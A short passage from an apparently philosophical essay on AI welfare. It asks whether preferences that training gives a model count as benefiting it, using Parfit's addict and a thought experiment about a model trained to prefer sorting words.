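Perhaps only the default assistant's preferences count. Training strongly shapes them, although Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives easily explain all the preferences they found. Coming from training wouldn't by itself make these preferences count for less, just as Ana's upbringing doesn't make her tastes count for less. But developers can choose which preferences to train, as Parfit could choose what his addict would want. A company could train a model to choose sorting words over every other task and then give it endless lists to sort. This would be a very easy way to benefit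 the model if sorting appealed to it, but if the model were only disposed to choose sorting, the company wouldn't have benefited it at all. The model's choices could be exactly the same in both cases.
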